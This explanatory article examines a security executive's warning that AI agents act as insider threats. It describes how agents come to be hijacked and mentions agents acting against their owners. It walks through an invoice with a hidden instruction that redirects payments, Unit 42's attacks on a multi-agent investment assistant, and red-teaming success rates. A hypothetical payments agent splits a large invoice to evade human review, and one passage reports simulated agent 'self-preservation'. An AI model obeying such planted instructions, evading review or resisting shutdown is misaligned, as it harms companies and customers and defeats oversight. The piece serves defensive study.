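# Wendi Whitmore's warning that AI agents are becoming an insider threat to companies

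## Who Wendi Whitmore is and what she predicted

Wendi Whitmore is the Chief Security Intelligence Officer of Palo Alto Networks, an American cybersecurity company. She warned that AI agents, which companies were adopting quickly and often with wide permissions, would become a major insider threat in 2026. The warning first appeared in a set of company predictions in November 2025, and she repeated it in a January 2026 interview with The Register, a technology news site. Palo Alto Networks sells products meant to protect companies against this threat, so it has a commercial interest in the warning.

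An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as sending email or moving money, as well as to produce text. A chatbot that only drafts a refund letter is not an agent in this sense, but it becomes one when a company connects it to the payments system and lets it issue the refund.

Security specialists use "insider threat" for the risk of harm from someone or something that already has legitimate access to an organisation's systems. The usual example is an employee who copies the customer list before leaving for a competitor. Defences against outside intruders do little to stop the employee, who doesn't need to break in.

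A machine identity is a credential that belongs to software or a device instead of a person, like the key that a backup program uses to open a database. Palo Alto Networks often quotes a ratio of 82 machine identities to each human employee, but that figure includes the identities of many ordinary programs as well as those of AI agents.

Whitmore has spent most of her career dealing with computer break-ins. According to Aspen Digital's short professional profile, *Wendi Whitmore*, she began as a special agent investigating computer crime for the US Air Force Office of Special Investigations. She later held executive posts at Mandiant and CrowdStrike, two firms that companies call in after a breach, and led IBM's X-Force teams for incident response and threat intelligence. She then moved to Palo Alto Networks, where she headed Unit 42, its threat intelligence and incident response team, before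 taking her present post. She was also an inaugural member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US Department of Homeland Security launched to examine major cyber incidents. Her experience makes her account of what intruders do inside a network more credible, but it is weaker support for a forecast of how fast companies will adopt a new kind of software. Palo Alto Networks' predictions about adoption rely on outside estimates.

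### From attackers' weapon to insider

In IBM's *Agentic AI* (2025), a podcast episode released on 22 April of that year, Whitmore and the IBM engineer David Levy discussed how AI agents would affect security. According to getAbstract's *Agentic AI* (2025), a summary of the episode, she described agentic AI as AI with "arms and legs" and worried most about speed, since attackers could now coordinate malware, deception and ransom negotiations in seconds. She also brought up prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI model reads, so that it follows the attacker instead of its user. The insiders in that conversation were employees who used AI tools without approval, which security people call "shadow AI"; she was not yet calling agents insiders.

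Palo Alto Networks later adapted the episode into a first-person essay, *Why Culture Is the First Line of Defense in the Age of Agentic AI*. In it, Whitmore credits the "arms and legs" image to her chief executive, Nikesh Arora. She says technology and security chiefs ask her which AI applications their departments are using and what company data people are feeding into them. The concern is that an employee will accidentally leak confidential information by pasting it into a public tool. Her main remedy is a workforce that feels responsible for security and speaks up when something looks wrong, which suits a problem that people cause.

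A month after the podcast, Whitmore testified to the House Committee on Homeland Security at a field hearing at Stanford University. In her *Written Testimony* of 28 May, Whitmore (2025) called agentic AI a significant escalation of the threat from attackers, who would in future have systems able to carry out multi-step operations without human help. The document's entry on "insider threat" concerns North Korea, whose operatives target companies to steal information and extort money for the state. Such cases had tripled in 2024. She mentioned a company's own agents as a source of risk only in passing, in a list of AI assets that the company should check. She also welcomed agents as a help to defenders, who can use them to automate part of their response to an attack. In her spoken opening statement, printed in the official record, *Innovation Nation* (House Committee on Homeland Security,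 2025), she talked about adversaries using AI for speed and scale and did not mention agents.

Attackers can also use AI agents of their own, rather than take over a company's, and Whitmore's concern there is speed. In May she told Congress that, in a controlled experiment, her company's researchers had found that AI assistance could cut the time to data theft to 25 minutes. She called this a hundredfold gain, which implies a starting point of about 42 hours. Her *Written Testimony* of 10 December to the House Committee on Financial Services (Whitmore, 2025) gives 25 minutes as the length of a whole simulated ransomware campaign, from reconnaissance to data theft. It also says that attacks had become 100 times faster in four years. In May, however, she had said that real incidents were about three times faster than in 2021, and the hundredfold figure had come only from the experiment.

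Palo Alto Networks published its forecasts for 2026, *6 Predictions for the AI Economy*, on 18 November 2025, with an introduction signed by Wendi Whitmore. Her only signed statement on AI agents as insiders begins "Insider threats can take the form of a rogue AI agent" and goes on to mention goal hijacking, tool misuse (getting an agent to use a permitted function for a purpose its owner did not intend) and gaining higher privileges, all faster than people can intervene.

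The second of the six predictions, which is unsigned and therefore the company's, contains the fuller and stronger version of the warning. In it, the company describes an agent as a potent "insider threat". Its reasoning is roughly that an agent has privileged access to a company's data and systems so that it can do useful work, runs at all hours, and is trusted by other systems by default. An attacker who gets one well-made prompt injection past the agent, or finds a way to misuse one of its tools, gains all of that access. The company's examples of what could follow are trades that nobody ordered, deleted backups and the theft of an entire customer database.

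Palo Alto Networks therefore predicted that in 2026 "adversaries will no longer make humans their primary target" and will go after agents instead. It also predicted that businesses would widely adopt a new class of AI governance tools, including an "AI firewall" that blocks attacks on agents while they run. The company sells tools of this kind, and Whitmore listed "AI runtime protection" as part of its offering when she addressed the Financial Services committee in December.

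The press release issued with the predictions also separates the company's claims from Whitmore's. Palo Alto Networks (2025) used the phrase "autonomous insider" in its own voice, while the quotation it attributed to Whitmore is about attackers' speed and the opportunity for defenders, and does not mention insiders. By introducing the report, she lent her name to its boldest claim, that attackers would turn from humans to agents. In her own sentence, she claims only that an insider threat *can* take this form, which is much harder to dispute.

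Her word "rogue" is also ambiguous. It might mean a hijacked agent, which an outsider has turned to their own ends, or a misaligned agent, which acts against its owner's wishes without an outsider's direction. The two need different defences, because screening out malicious instructions doesn't stop an agent that misbehaves without them. The term "goal hijacking" suggests she means the hijacked kind, as does the company's scenario, in which an adversary always starts the trouble.

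Three weeks later, in the December testimony, Whitmore no longer used the insider label. She set out four security needs for organisations that adopt AI: tracking the outside AI tools that staff use, protecting the underlying infrastructure and data, building AI applications safely, and monitoring and controlling their agents. She came somewhat closer to describing the misaligned kind of agent when she wrote that agents can take "unpredictable actions that are difficult to monitor with legacy methods". It is hard to know how much to read into the missing label, since the testimony gave legislators a policy roadmap rather than a list of predictions. The idea of the agent as an insider was still present in the controls she proposed for agents, which include least privilege (giving each user or program only the access that its task needs) and separation of duties. Companies have long used both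 against dishonest employees.

Whitmore then spoke to The Register, and Jessica Lyons wrote up the interview in January 2026. This account relies on two trade publications that summarised Lyons's article. According to SC Media's *AI agents shape up to be leading insider threat this year*, Whitmore used the term "superuser problem" for agents that gain wide access without proper oversight, and described future "doppelganger" agents that could approve transactions or contracts on an executive's behalf. She also said that the risk of prompt injection remained unresolved. Today's General Counsel's *AI Agents Are an Emerging Insider Risk Companies Can't Ignore* (16 January 2026) adds that organisations are under pressure to deploy agents faster than they can work out how to review them for security, a cause that was less prominent in November.

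The two summaries differ on how strong her claim was. SC Media's headline calls agents the "leading" insider threat of the year, but the article itself calls them only a major internal security risk. Today's General Counsel, which also gets her job title slightly wrong, calls the threat "significant". To be the leading insider threat, agents would have to do more damage than careless and dishonest employees, while some serious cases would be enough to make them a significant one. "Major" is the safer reading because it fits both accounts and doesn't depend on a headline.

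Her later public remarks in 2026 moved away from the insider theme. Schwab Network's *Fighting AI with AI* (2026) summarises a television interview on 23 March in which she discussed how attackers weaponise AI and named compromised identity as the biggest risk to victims. That could include agents' credentials, but the summary does not mention them. By July she had returned to the concern of her 2025 podcast. Cyber Magazine (2026) quoted her as saying that "time is becoming the dominant risk variable" when AI finds and exploits software flaws faster than organisations can respond. She thought the main question for a company was shifting from whether it could stop an attack to whether it could keep operating during one. No predictions by her for 2027 seem to have appeared by early December 2026, although the previous year's set had come out in mid-November.

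### The optimistic half of the forecast

The November prediction that calls an agent an insider threat begins by arguing for more of them, and Whitmore does not advise companies to keep agents out in any of these statements. The company puts the shortage of cybersecurity workers at 4.8 million and describes existing teams as worn out by the volume of alerts. It presents agents as the "force multiplier" these teams had lacked, which would sort the alerts and block some attacks within seconds under the direction of human staff. Whitmore made a similar point to The Register, according to Today's General Counsel, which gives the examples of agents that match a company's internal threat intelligence against public warning signs and classify alerts for automatic handling.

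Whitmore gave Congress figures for what this kind of automation can do. On an average day, she wrote, Palo Alto Networks takes in 90 billion events from its own networks, and its AI-driven security centre reduces them to 26,000 alerts and then to a single incident that a person has to investigate. One customer, a financial markets utility, cut its average response time from 24 hours to 14 minutes. These are a vendor's figures about its own product, from customers it chose to describe, and they cover AI in security operations generally, not just agents. The company believes benefits like these are at risk if fear of agents slows their adoption.

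But the more an agent relieves the staff shortage, the more harm it can do if hijacked. An agent that only sorts alerts needs only permission to read logs. One that closes alerts or repairs systems without asking anybody needs permission to make changes, and whoever hijacks it gets that permission too.

The company nevertheless expected defenders to come out ahead, and it named 2026 the "Year of the Defender". The phrase began as the company's, in the press release and the unsigned closing pages of the predictions report. Whitmore was milder in the release, where she said that "the ultimate opportunity is for defenders". But the company then published much of the report's introduction and ending as an essay under her byline, Palo Alto Networks' *2026: The Year of the Defender*, which predicts that the defender will "finally and decisively pull ahead". The essay also quotes Lee Klarich, the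 company's chief technology and product officer, who believes that AI can benefit defenders far more than attackers. He still held that view in 2026, when he told the trade publication CRN, in *Palo Alto Networks CTO Lee Klarich*, that customers of the company's automated security platform were starting to fix problems in minutes instead of days.

The company predicted both a surge of attacks on agents and a good year for defenders, and reconciled the two by forecasting a "great divergence" between businesses that combined autonomy with control and businesses that gambled on unsecured agents and "paid the price". This forecast is nearly impossible to refute, since one can count any company that suffers a breach among the gamblers afterwards. The predictions that attackers would turn from people to agents and that businesses would widely buy runtime protection are specific enough to test.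 The essay suggests that proof of defenders pulling ahead could be an autonomous platform stopping the first major AI-driven global attack within minutes, or insurers giving significant discounts to companies whose security centres run without human operators.

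## How an AI agent comes to act as an insider

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads suppliers' emails, can change their bank details on file, and releases up to 60 payments an hour of at most $10,000 each. Outsiders have no password for the payments system, but they don't need one if they can get the agent to follow a single instruction. Whitmore's warning is mainly about this situation.

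An AI agent comes to act as an insider in five stages. The company deploys the agent in a hurry, gives it credentials, lets it read outside material and lets it use tools. Finally, the agent's actions look legitimate in the company's logs. Something can go wrong at each stage, and the first two can go wrong without an attacker.

### Hurried deployment and wide access

Whitmore told The Register about the rush to deploy agents. Today's General Counsel treats that rush as a risk in itself, separate from any outside attack, because automation outpaces the people who are supposed to govern it.

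A company may not know which agents it has. Palo Alto Networks' 2026 ebook *AI Agents as Both Third-Party Risk and Insider Threat* describes how some agents arrive in updates to software the company already uses. Others begin as a developer's experiment, running on an old service account (a login meant for software) that nobody remembers to cancel. The finance department in the example might switch on its payments agent as a new feature of its accounting software without the security team knowing.

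The agent then needs credentials. It can have its own identity or use the login of the employee it helps, which is quicker to set up. An agent that uses the finance manager's login can do whatever the manager can, including opening the payroll, even if its job only involves invoices. According to the ebook, agents typically receive permissions at set-up that go far beyond what any task requires. This generalisation comes from a company that sells access controls, but it is plausible because somebody fixes a missing permission as soon as it stops the work, while an unnecessary one causes no trouble until an attack.

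Whitmore's "superuser problem" arises when an AI agent has both wide access and no oversight. In computing, a superuser is an account that can do anything on a system. A human system administrator also has wide access, but a manager answers for what the administrator does. An unsupervised agent with little access can't do much harm.

Access also tends to grow without any attack, which increases what an attacker gains from a successful one. The ebook describes agents that call other agents and pass on part of their access each time. In one example, a finance agent connects to an outside pricing service, which starts a second agent that works inside the company's network with the first one's credentials. When a project ends, the company may also abandon the agent but leave its credentials working.

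### Why a hidden instruction works

The payments agent has to read email from suppliers, and anybody can send it email. Suppose an attacker sends an ordinary-looking invoice containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the supplier's bank details with a new account before paying. An employee who opens the invoice won't see the instruction, but the agent's AI model receives it with the rest of the text and may act on it. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no access to the agent and only writes something that it will later read.

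The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises the country on computer security, explained the weakness in a blog post on 8 December 2025. The post, by David C., the centre's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with an older attack called SQL injection. In that attack, somebody types part of a database command into a web form, for example in the name field, and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database can never treat the text as a command.

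*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, argues that language models do not separate instructions from the material they are meant to work on. A model takes in the developer's instructions, the user's request and the supplier's email as one run of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

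Developers try to add the missing distinction by wrapping each stretch of text in a label that gives its source, such as the user or a tool, and training models to give text from tools less authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models represent these labels internally. They put identical passages under different labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise each label from the model's internal activity. Because only the labels varied, the probe could not rely on differences between the passages.

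They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening that included some of the model's own reasoning. The average probability it assigned to that text being reasoning was 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's words. So the style of the text mattered far more than its label. This case study used one open model, but the researchers found the same pattern in others. The measure also predicted real failures. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about the source of the text to 70% where it measured the most.

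The payments agent can therefore treat a sentence in a supplier's email as an order from the finance manager if it sounds like one. Many attempts to exploit this still fail. Ye and colleagues found that most of the models they tested almost always ignored a simple hidden command to upload a file of secrets. They explain that the models had learned to recognise a familiar kind of attack, which is less dependable than recognising where the text came from, because an attacker can always find an unfamiliar wording.

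How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on the model and on the test. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with AI laboratories and government institutes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attempt had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a test of agents doing legal work, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found much higher rates, from 9.5% for an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 to 66.2% for one built on GPT-5.2. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, partly because the competition counted every failed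 draft of an attack and required concealment.

Even at the lowest rate, an attacker who keeps trying may well succeed. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. But unlike most real attackers, the competitors could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn with the agent, and don't offer them as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Newer models have come out since both tests.

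### The confused deputy

After the hidden instruction gets through, the agent still has to act on it, and this part of the problem is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a story he calls nearly true about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics. Customers could also name a file where the compiler would write debugging information.

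The company kept its billing records in the same directory as the statistics. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging information there. Nobody broke in and every check worked as intended, but the compiler overwrote the bills because the operating system found that it had permission to write to that file.

According to Hardy, the fault arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which it was using. His solution was a "capability", a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file but would have none for the billing file, so the trick would fail.

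The payments agent is a deputy of this kind, because it reads a supplier's words and acts with the company's authority. Hardy's programmers could rewrite the compiler to state whose authority it was using each time it wrote a file. But a language model chooses an action based on all of its text at once, so there is no line of code in the model where a programmer could add such a statement. David C calls models "inherently confusable" for this reason. He advises designers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. The payments agent has one tool that changes bank details and another that releases money.

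This is tool misuse because both functions would work exactly as the company built them. Prompt injection gets an instruction into the agent, and tool misuse is what the agent then does with its permissions. The most effective attacks in the legal tests relied on tool misuse. In one, hidden text changed the recipient of a confidential email, so an agent with permission to send email sent it to the wrong person. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* reports that this worked in up to 88.2% of attempts on the most vulnerable agent. Such misuse is hard to spot because the harmful act is nearly the same as the agent's normal work.

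### Unit 42's tests

Palo Alto Networks had tested attacks of this kind before it made its predictions. In May 2025 its Unit 42 team published an experiment with an investment assistant made up of three agents. One talked to the customer and assigned work to the other two, another searched the web for financial news, and the third managed the customer's portfolio and could query a database, buy and sell shares, and run code. Unit 42 built the assistant in two popular open-source toolkits, CrewAI and AutoGen, using the same instructions, models and tools in both. It filled the database with made-up customers.

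The team then tried nine attacks on each version. Three of them only extracted information about the assistant itself: which agents it contained, what instructions they had and how their tools worked. In the others, the attacker

- used the news agent's web reader to reach a private server on the company's internal network;
- had the portfolio agent run code that stole files of credentials;
- had it run code that stole an access token for the company's cloud account;
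- sent a database command through one of the tools to copy other customers' transactions;
- asked for a transaction by its number when it belonged to somebody else;
- planted instructions on a web page that made the assistant send a user's conversation to the attacker.

Unit 42 found that most of the weaknesses came from insecure design, wrong settings and unsafe tools, so a company couldn't avoid them by choosing a different toolkit. It also found that an attacker doesn't always need prompt injection. The request for somebody else's transaction contained nothing suspicious, and it worked because the tool never checked whose transaction it was.

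These tests show that the attacks are possible, but Unit 42 designed both the attacks and the target, and it gives no success rates. In eight of the nine attacks, the attacker was a customer typing directly to the assistant. Only the web page attack resembles the payments example, where the attacker can only leave text for the agent to find. For that attack, Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already knew the tool's name and how to call it. Some of the other attacks relied on ordinary software faults that programmers were fixing long before agents existed. The missing ownership check, for example, would be just as dangerous behind a normal website.

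### What the logs show, and what it could cost

If the payments agent uses the finance manager's login, the log will show that the finance manager changed a supplier's bank details at 10:14 and released a payment at 10:15. The manager often does both. Palo Alto Networks notes in its ebook that agents working in a browser under an employee's credentials look like typical user sessions to security tools. The information technology association ISACA calls the result an "attribution gap" in *The Unwitting Accomplice Behind the Modern Insider Threat*, meaning that it may be impossible to tell who or what acted when agents have no identities of their own.

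The agent's own report may not reveal the attack either. In one scenario from Gray Swan's competition, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent email. A hidden instruction in a marketing message made the assistant mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The answer looked normal, and the user would have missed the deadline. A full record of the agent's actions usually exists, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that such records are too long and complicated for people to check effectively.

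Suppose, then, that nobody at the invented company notices the hidden instruction for four hours. The most it can lose in that time is

60 payments an hour × 4 hours × $10,000 = $2.4 million.

The real loss would probably be lower than this ceiling, because changing one supplier's bank details diverts only that supplier's payments. To reach the ceiling, the attacker would have to redirect every payment the agent makes, and each would have to be for the full $10,000. But the calculation shows why speed matters so much in Whitmore's account. A clerk who could release six payments an hour would have a ceiling of $240,000 over the same four hours. The calculation also leaves out later losses. If the company stops the agent but doesn't correct the bank details, its staff will go on paying the attacker.

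### Two kinds of doppelganger

The term "doppelgänger" has two meanings in Whitmore's warning. In the predictions report she introduced, a "CEO doppelgänger" is a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a chief executive good enough to give orders in real time. Palo Alto Networks fears that one forged order could set off a series of automated actions, because agents carry out commands without a person in between. The company's related article, *CEO Doppelgängers*, cites Whitmore's remark that attackers can copy a voice from a five-to-ten-second recording.

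In SC Media's report of the interview, the doppelganger is instead an executive's own agent, with the power to approve transactions or contracts. The executive wants the agent to have that power, so nothing has been forged. But an attacker who hijacks the agent gains nearly the executive's authority over such approvals, which is an extreme form of the superuser problem.

If a deepfake of the chief executive orders the payments agent to pay a new supplier, the agent does its job properly, and the mistake is accepting the order as genuine. Better proof of identity would help in that case, but not when an executive's real agent has read a malicious email, because that agent's identity is genuine. Both problems can occur together if a forged executive gives orders to the real executive's agent. *CEO Doppelgängers* makes the two problems harder to distinguish by starting with the avatars that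 companies make of their own executives and then moving on to forgeries.

### How well the insider analogy fits

An AI agent is most like an insider in its access and in the trust other systems give it. Companies therefore have good reason to apply to agents the precautions they already take with staff, such as limiting what any one person can do alone.

The claim that agents steal data faster than people has weaker support. Palo Alto Networks writes in its ebook that a human insider might need hours or days to steal data, and a compromised agent only minutes. It cites its own *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework*, which is about attackers who use their own AI agents. Software can copy files faster than a person can, but that work didn't measure what a company's own agent does once hijacked.

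The analogy with a dishonest employee fits badly because a hijacked agent has no motive of its own. A dishonest employee wants money or has a grievance, and companies screen applicants, look out for resentful staff and threaten to prosecute. These measures are useless against a hijacked agent, which is most like an honest clerk who falls for a fake invoice. It still counts as an insider threat because the term also covers careless people, and ISACA notes that companies still regard negligent insiders as a bigger risk than malicious ones.

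Even the comparison to an honest clerk is imperfect. Clerks differ from one another, so a trick that fools one may make the next suspicious, but many companies' agents run on the same few models. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on models from several developers. A criminal who finds an effective wording could therefore use it against many companies at once.

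Mrityunjay Gautam, a security chief at the grocery delivery company Instacart, takes the analogy further. He argues that companies can't secure agents like other software and should treat them as "thinking entities". Rasmussen (2026) reports his view in *AI agents are the new insider threat*, an article published by Okta, which sells identity software. Treating agents this way is sensible if it leads a company to give each one its own identity and a manager who answers for it. But Unit 42's experiment suggests he goes too far, because several of its attacks would have failed against tools with ordinary software checks.

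The analogy fits a misaligned agent better, because the closest human counterpart is a disloyal employee. But Whitmore says little about this case. She uses the word "rogue", and refers to "unpredictable actions" in her December testimony, without explaining how an agent might start to misbehave by itself. A short passage in the company's ebook, based on simulations by the AI company Anthropic, attributes an "instinct for self-preservation" to agents, which is a lot to conclude from simulated behaviour.

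A payments agent can be misaligned without having anything like an instinct. Suppose it is told to pay every supplier on time, and the $10,000 limit exists so that a person will review any larger bill. If a $30,000 invoice is due that afternoon, the agent might split it into three payments and send them. Because the supplier is real and the email contains no hidden text, a filter that looks for malicious instructions would find nothing to block.

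## The controls she recommends and their limits

In her December 2025 testimony, Whitmore listed six controls for companies that use AI agents: identity-first controls, least privilege, scoped tool permissions, separation of duties, rules for how agents communicate, and runtime monitoring. She also asked for an inventory of AI tools, audit logs and oversight by the board. Runtime monitoring can screen what an agent reads, but the other measures do little to keep a hidden instruction from reaching it. Most of them limit what the agent can do after reading one. That is sensible if prompt injection may never be fully preventable, as David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks.

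### Inventory and identity

A company can't restrict an agent it doesn't know about, so Whitmore wants companies to keep searching for the AI tools and agents their staff use, including unapproved ones. She also wants financial firms to rank their AI systems by risk and write down what each is for. The written purpose helps later, because a firm has to know an agent's job to judge whether its permissions are excessive. But an inventory doesn't by itself limit what an agent can do. In the payments example, the security team would learn that the finance department had switched on an agent, and the agent would keep all its permissions.

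Haider Pasha, who also works for Palo Alto Networks, recommends stricter measures in *Agentic AI and the Looming Board-Level Security Crisis* (2025). Pasha says companies should keep a live register of each agent's owner, data access and controls, and allow an action only if they can tie it to an authorised identity and an auditable purpose.

Identity-first controls give each agent its own credentials. A payments agent with its own identity couldn't open the payroll just because the finance manager can, and the log would show that the agent changed the bank details at 10:14. Staff could also cancel the agent's access without locking out the manager. The other limits depend on this step because, as ISACA points out, a company may be unable to enforce limits on agents that lack distinct identities. But a hijacked agent would still pass identity checks because its credentials are genuine.

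### Least privilege and scoped tools

Least privilege determines whether the payments agent has a payments tool, and a scoped tool permission limits how it can use that tool. For example, the agent might be allowed to pay only suppliers already on file, and only against an invoice that matches an order. Both controls take effect when a hijacked agent tries to act. In Unit 42's experiment with an investment assistant, one tool fetched transactions without checking whose they were. A narrower permission would have stopped the attack that exploited this.

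Users often undo least privilege by giving an agent all of their own access. Gautam, Instacart's security chief, considers this one of the most dangerous habits he sees. Rasmussen says his team checks what data an agent is supposed to use, the minimum it needs, and whether its permissions match.

Tim Rains, the security chief of the home security company ADT, doubts that anyone can always work out that minimum. Traditional software should give the same output for the same input, but an agent may take a different route each time. "Can you predict what they need?" he asks in Okta's *ADT CISO Tim Rains on why AI agent access is crucial* (2026). For example, an assistant told to sort out a customer's complaint might need the order history, the delivery system, the refunds tool or none of them. Granting all three in advance largely abandons least privilege, but the assistant cannot do the job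 if it lacks a tool it needs. The objection is much weaker for the payments agent, which does the same job every day. Companies could therefore give their riskiest permissions only to agents with narrow jobs.

Okta, which sells identity software, suggests just-in-time access, which an agent gets for one task and loses when the task ends. It also recommends human approval for riskier actions and a quick way to withdraw access. Temporary access works well against forgotten agents because their credentials expire. It works less well when an attacker hijacks an agent in the middle of a task, because the agent still has access. A person or system also has to judge each request for access. A hijacked agent can give a plausible reason for its request, so the decision should depend on a record the agent can't create or change, such as an approved order in the accounts.

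### Separation of duties and human approval

Under separation of duties, one clerk changes a supplier's bank details and another releases the payment, so a thief has to corrupt or deceive both. A company can divide an agent's work the same way, but if the second worker is another agent that runs on the same model and reads the same email, one hidden instruction may hijack both. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked even across models from different developers. A person or an ordinary program that never reads the supplier's email is a better second check.

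Dividing work among agents makes the rules for how they communicate more important. Whitmore asks for "governance" of this communication but doesn't set out the rules. One rule might forbid an agent to pass on its credentials. That would have prevented the case in the company's ebook where an outside pricing service started a second agent with the finance agent's access. But it wouldn't stop a harmful message on a permitted channel. If the agent that reads email falsely tells the payments agent that a supplier has a new account, the message looks like normal business.

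The company could also restrict what the message can contain. For example, the agent that reads email might be allowed to pass on only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, which an ordinary program would compare with the order before paying. A successful injection might then change a number, but it couldn't introduce a new bank account. Pasha suggests something similar when he advises companies to use subagents (subordinate agents) for risky steps. This design is less flexible, because the agent could no longer pass on a supplier's request to be paid early or in two parts.

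Human approval has a different weakness, which Gautam compares to a known problem with login prompts. People who receive too many start accepting them without reading them. He told Rasmussen that users of agents "just keep saying yes" and eventually tell the agent to stop asking. If the payments agent needed approval for every payment, an employee who did nothing but review them would have one minute for each.

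Pasha would list irreversible actions in advance and always require a human to decide on them. This works well for an agent that mostly drafts documents and occasionally deletes one. It helps less with payments, because bank transfers are hard to reverse, so every payment would be on the list. His checklist also asks for a person at "release steps", which could bring back the flood of requests. A change of bank details is a better point for approval, since it is rarer than a payment and makes the theft possible. The employee should see the old and new account numbers directly from the supplier database, because a hijacked agent that writes its own approval request could describe the change as a routine update.

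### Runtime monitoring and kill switches

Whitmore's sixth control is monitoring for anomalous behaviour while an agent works. Palo Alto Networks goes further in the predictions report Whitmore introduced, proposing a "circuit breaker" layer for all of a company's AI systems. This layer would continuously test agents for flaws and act as an "AI firewall" that blocks prompt injections, malicious code, tool misuse and impersonated agents as they occur. Palo Alto Networks also proposes "kill switches" that stop individual agents.

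A monitor can examine what an agent reads or what it does. Screening what it reads can stop an attack before the agent acts, but unfamiliar wording can get past a filter just as it gets past a model. The attacker may not need to hide anything. An invoice with the visible sentence "Please note our new bank details" reads like one from an honest supplier that has changed banks, and a filter that blocked it would also block the honest supplier's invoice.

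Monitoring actions doesn't depend on the wording. A monitor could hold any payment made within a day of a change to bank details, whatever caused the change. It is hard to choose a rule that catches thefts without stopping too much ordinary work. Gautam also told Rasmussen that logs can reveal misbehaviour but don't show when an attacker has poisoned the context, the text the model is working from. A security team that relies on monitoring actions may therefore learn of an attack only when the agent tries to carry it out.

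Audit logs help investigators reconstruct an attack, and Whitmore wants them to cover the whole life of an AI system. But her testimony also gives reason to expect little from logs alone. She wrote that in 75% of breaches, existing logs should have revealed the abnormal behaviour, but the signals were buried and nobody acted on them.

Monitoring is also more dependable if the agent can't interfere with it. *Palo Alto Networks and NVIDIA want tighter control over AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a joint design that runs security software on a separate processor from the agent. NVIDIA's OpenShell software also isolates agents and restricts which files and networks they can reach. These barriers could stop an agent from sending a customer database to an unknown server, but they wouldn't stop the fraudulent payment, which would go through the company's normal connection to its bank.

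A kill switch works only after someone or something detects the attack, and it doesn't recover money already lost. If agents act as fast as Whitmore warns, an employee may trigger the switch too late. An automatic switch is faster, but every false alarm would stop the company from paying its suppliers.

### The payments agent with controls in place

Removing the payments agent's permission to change bank details blocks the attack described earlier. A hidden instruction might still hijack the agent, but the agent could only send money to accounts already on file. To receive the money, the attacker would have to be an approved supplier or deceive the employee who now makes the changes.

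The company can still reduce the possible loss if it lets the agent keep this right. The agent can release up to 60 payments an hour, and without further controls the company notices the attack after four hours.

| Controls | Calculation | Most it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 × 4 × $10,000 | $2.4 million |
| Detection within 30 minutes | 60 × 0.5 × $10,000 | $300,000 |
| Limit of $1,000 a payment | 60 × 4 × $1,000 | $240,000 |
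| Both | 60 × 0.5 × $1,000 | $30,000 |

The two controls together cut the ceiling to one-eightieth of its original level, but the $1,000 limit is more dependable. Ordinary software can enforce it every time, while detection within 30 minutes depends on a monitor recognising the attack. If the monitor fails, the ceiling rises to $240,000. The lower limit also sends more bills to a human approver, who may tire of them. Slowing the agent to six payments an hour would bring the ceiling down to $3,000, but would remove much of the reason for having an agent.

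A limit on each payment doesn't stop a misaligned agent from splitting a large invoice. Under the new limit, it could pay the $30,000 bill in 30 parts in half an hour. A daily cap for each supplier would prevent this, whether an outsider has hijacked the agent or it is misbehaving by itself.

### Board oversight and public policy

The board oversight that Whitmore requests is useful mainly because it makes someone choose these limits and answer for them. Pasha suggests a council drawn from across the company that meets monthly and reports to the board each quarter. The council can decide beforehand which actions an agent must never take alone, and refuse to approve an agent that nobody is responsible for, but it meets too rarely to respond to a four-hour attack.

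For public policy, Whitmore favours voluntary security frameworks. She also wants financial regulators to set up sandboxes where banks, insurers and payment companies could test AI systems under controlled conditions. Applicants would submit plans for protecting data, preventing misuse and measuring success. She asks legislators to base any new rules on risk and to avoid unintentionally restricting AI tools used for defence. This worry is reasonable, because a law requiring human approval for every automated decision might prevent some payment fraud but would also stop a security system from cutting off an intruder within seconds.

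Her worry is a good reason to draft rules carefully, but it doesn't show that they should be voluntary. A law could require a separate identity for each agent, a record of its actions and a second check on changes to bank details without impeding defensive AI much. The case for such a law is that a company gets the savings from deploying agents quickly, while its customers bear part of the harm if their data leaks. Whitmore's testimony supports this argument in describing a "persistent tendency to elevate cybersecurity only after an incident", because companies with that habit are the least likely to adopt a voluntary framework in time.

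The best argument for her position is that agents are changing so quickly that a detailed rule could soon be obsolete. Sandboxes would let regulators learn before they write one. A law that sets an outcome, such as being able to trace every payment to the person or agent that ordered it, would also stay useful longer than one that requires a particular product.

Whitmore's first recommendation is that policymakers recognise AI-driven security operations platforms as a best practice. This comes close to prescribing a product, since her company, Palo Alto Networks, sells such a platform. She also welcomed a US government purchasing agreement with the company as a sign of progress in policy.

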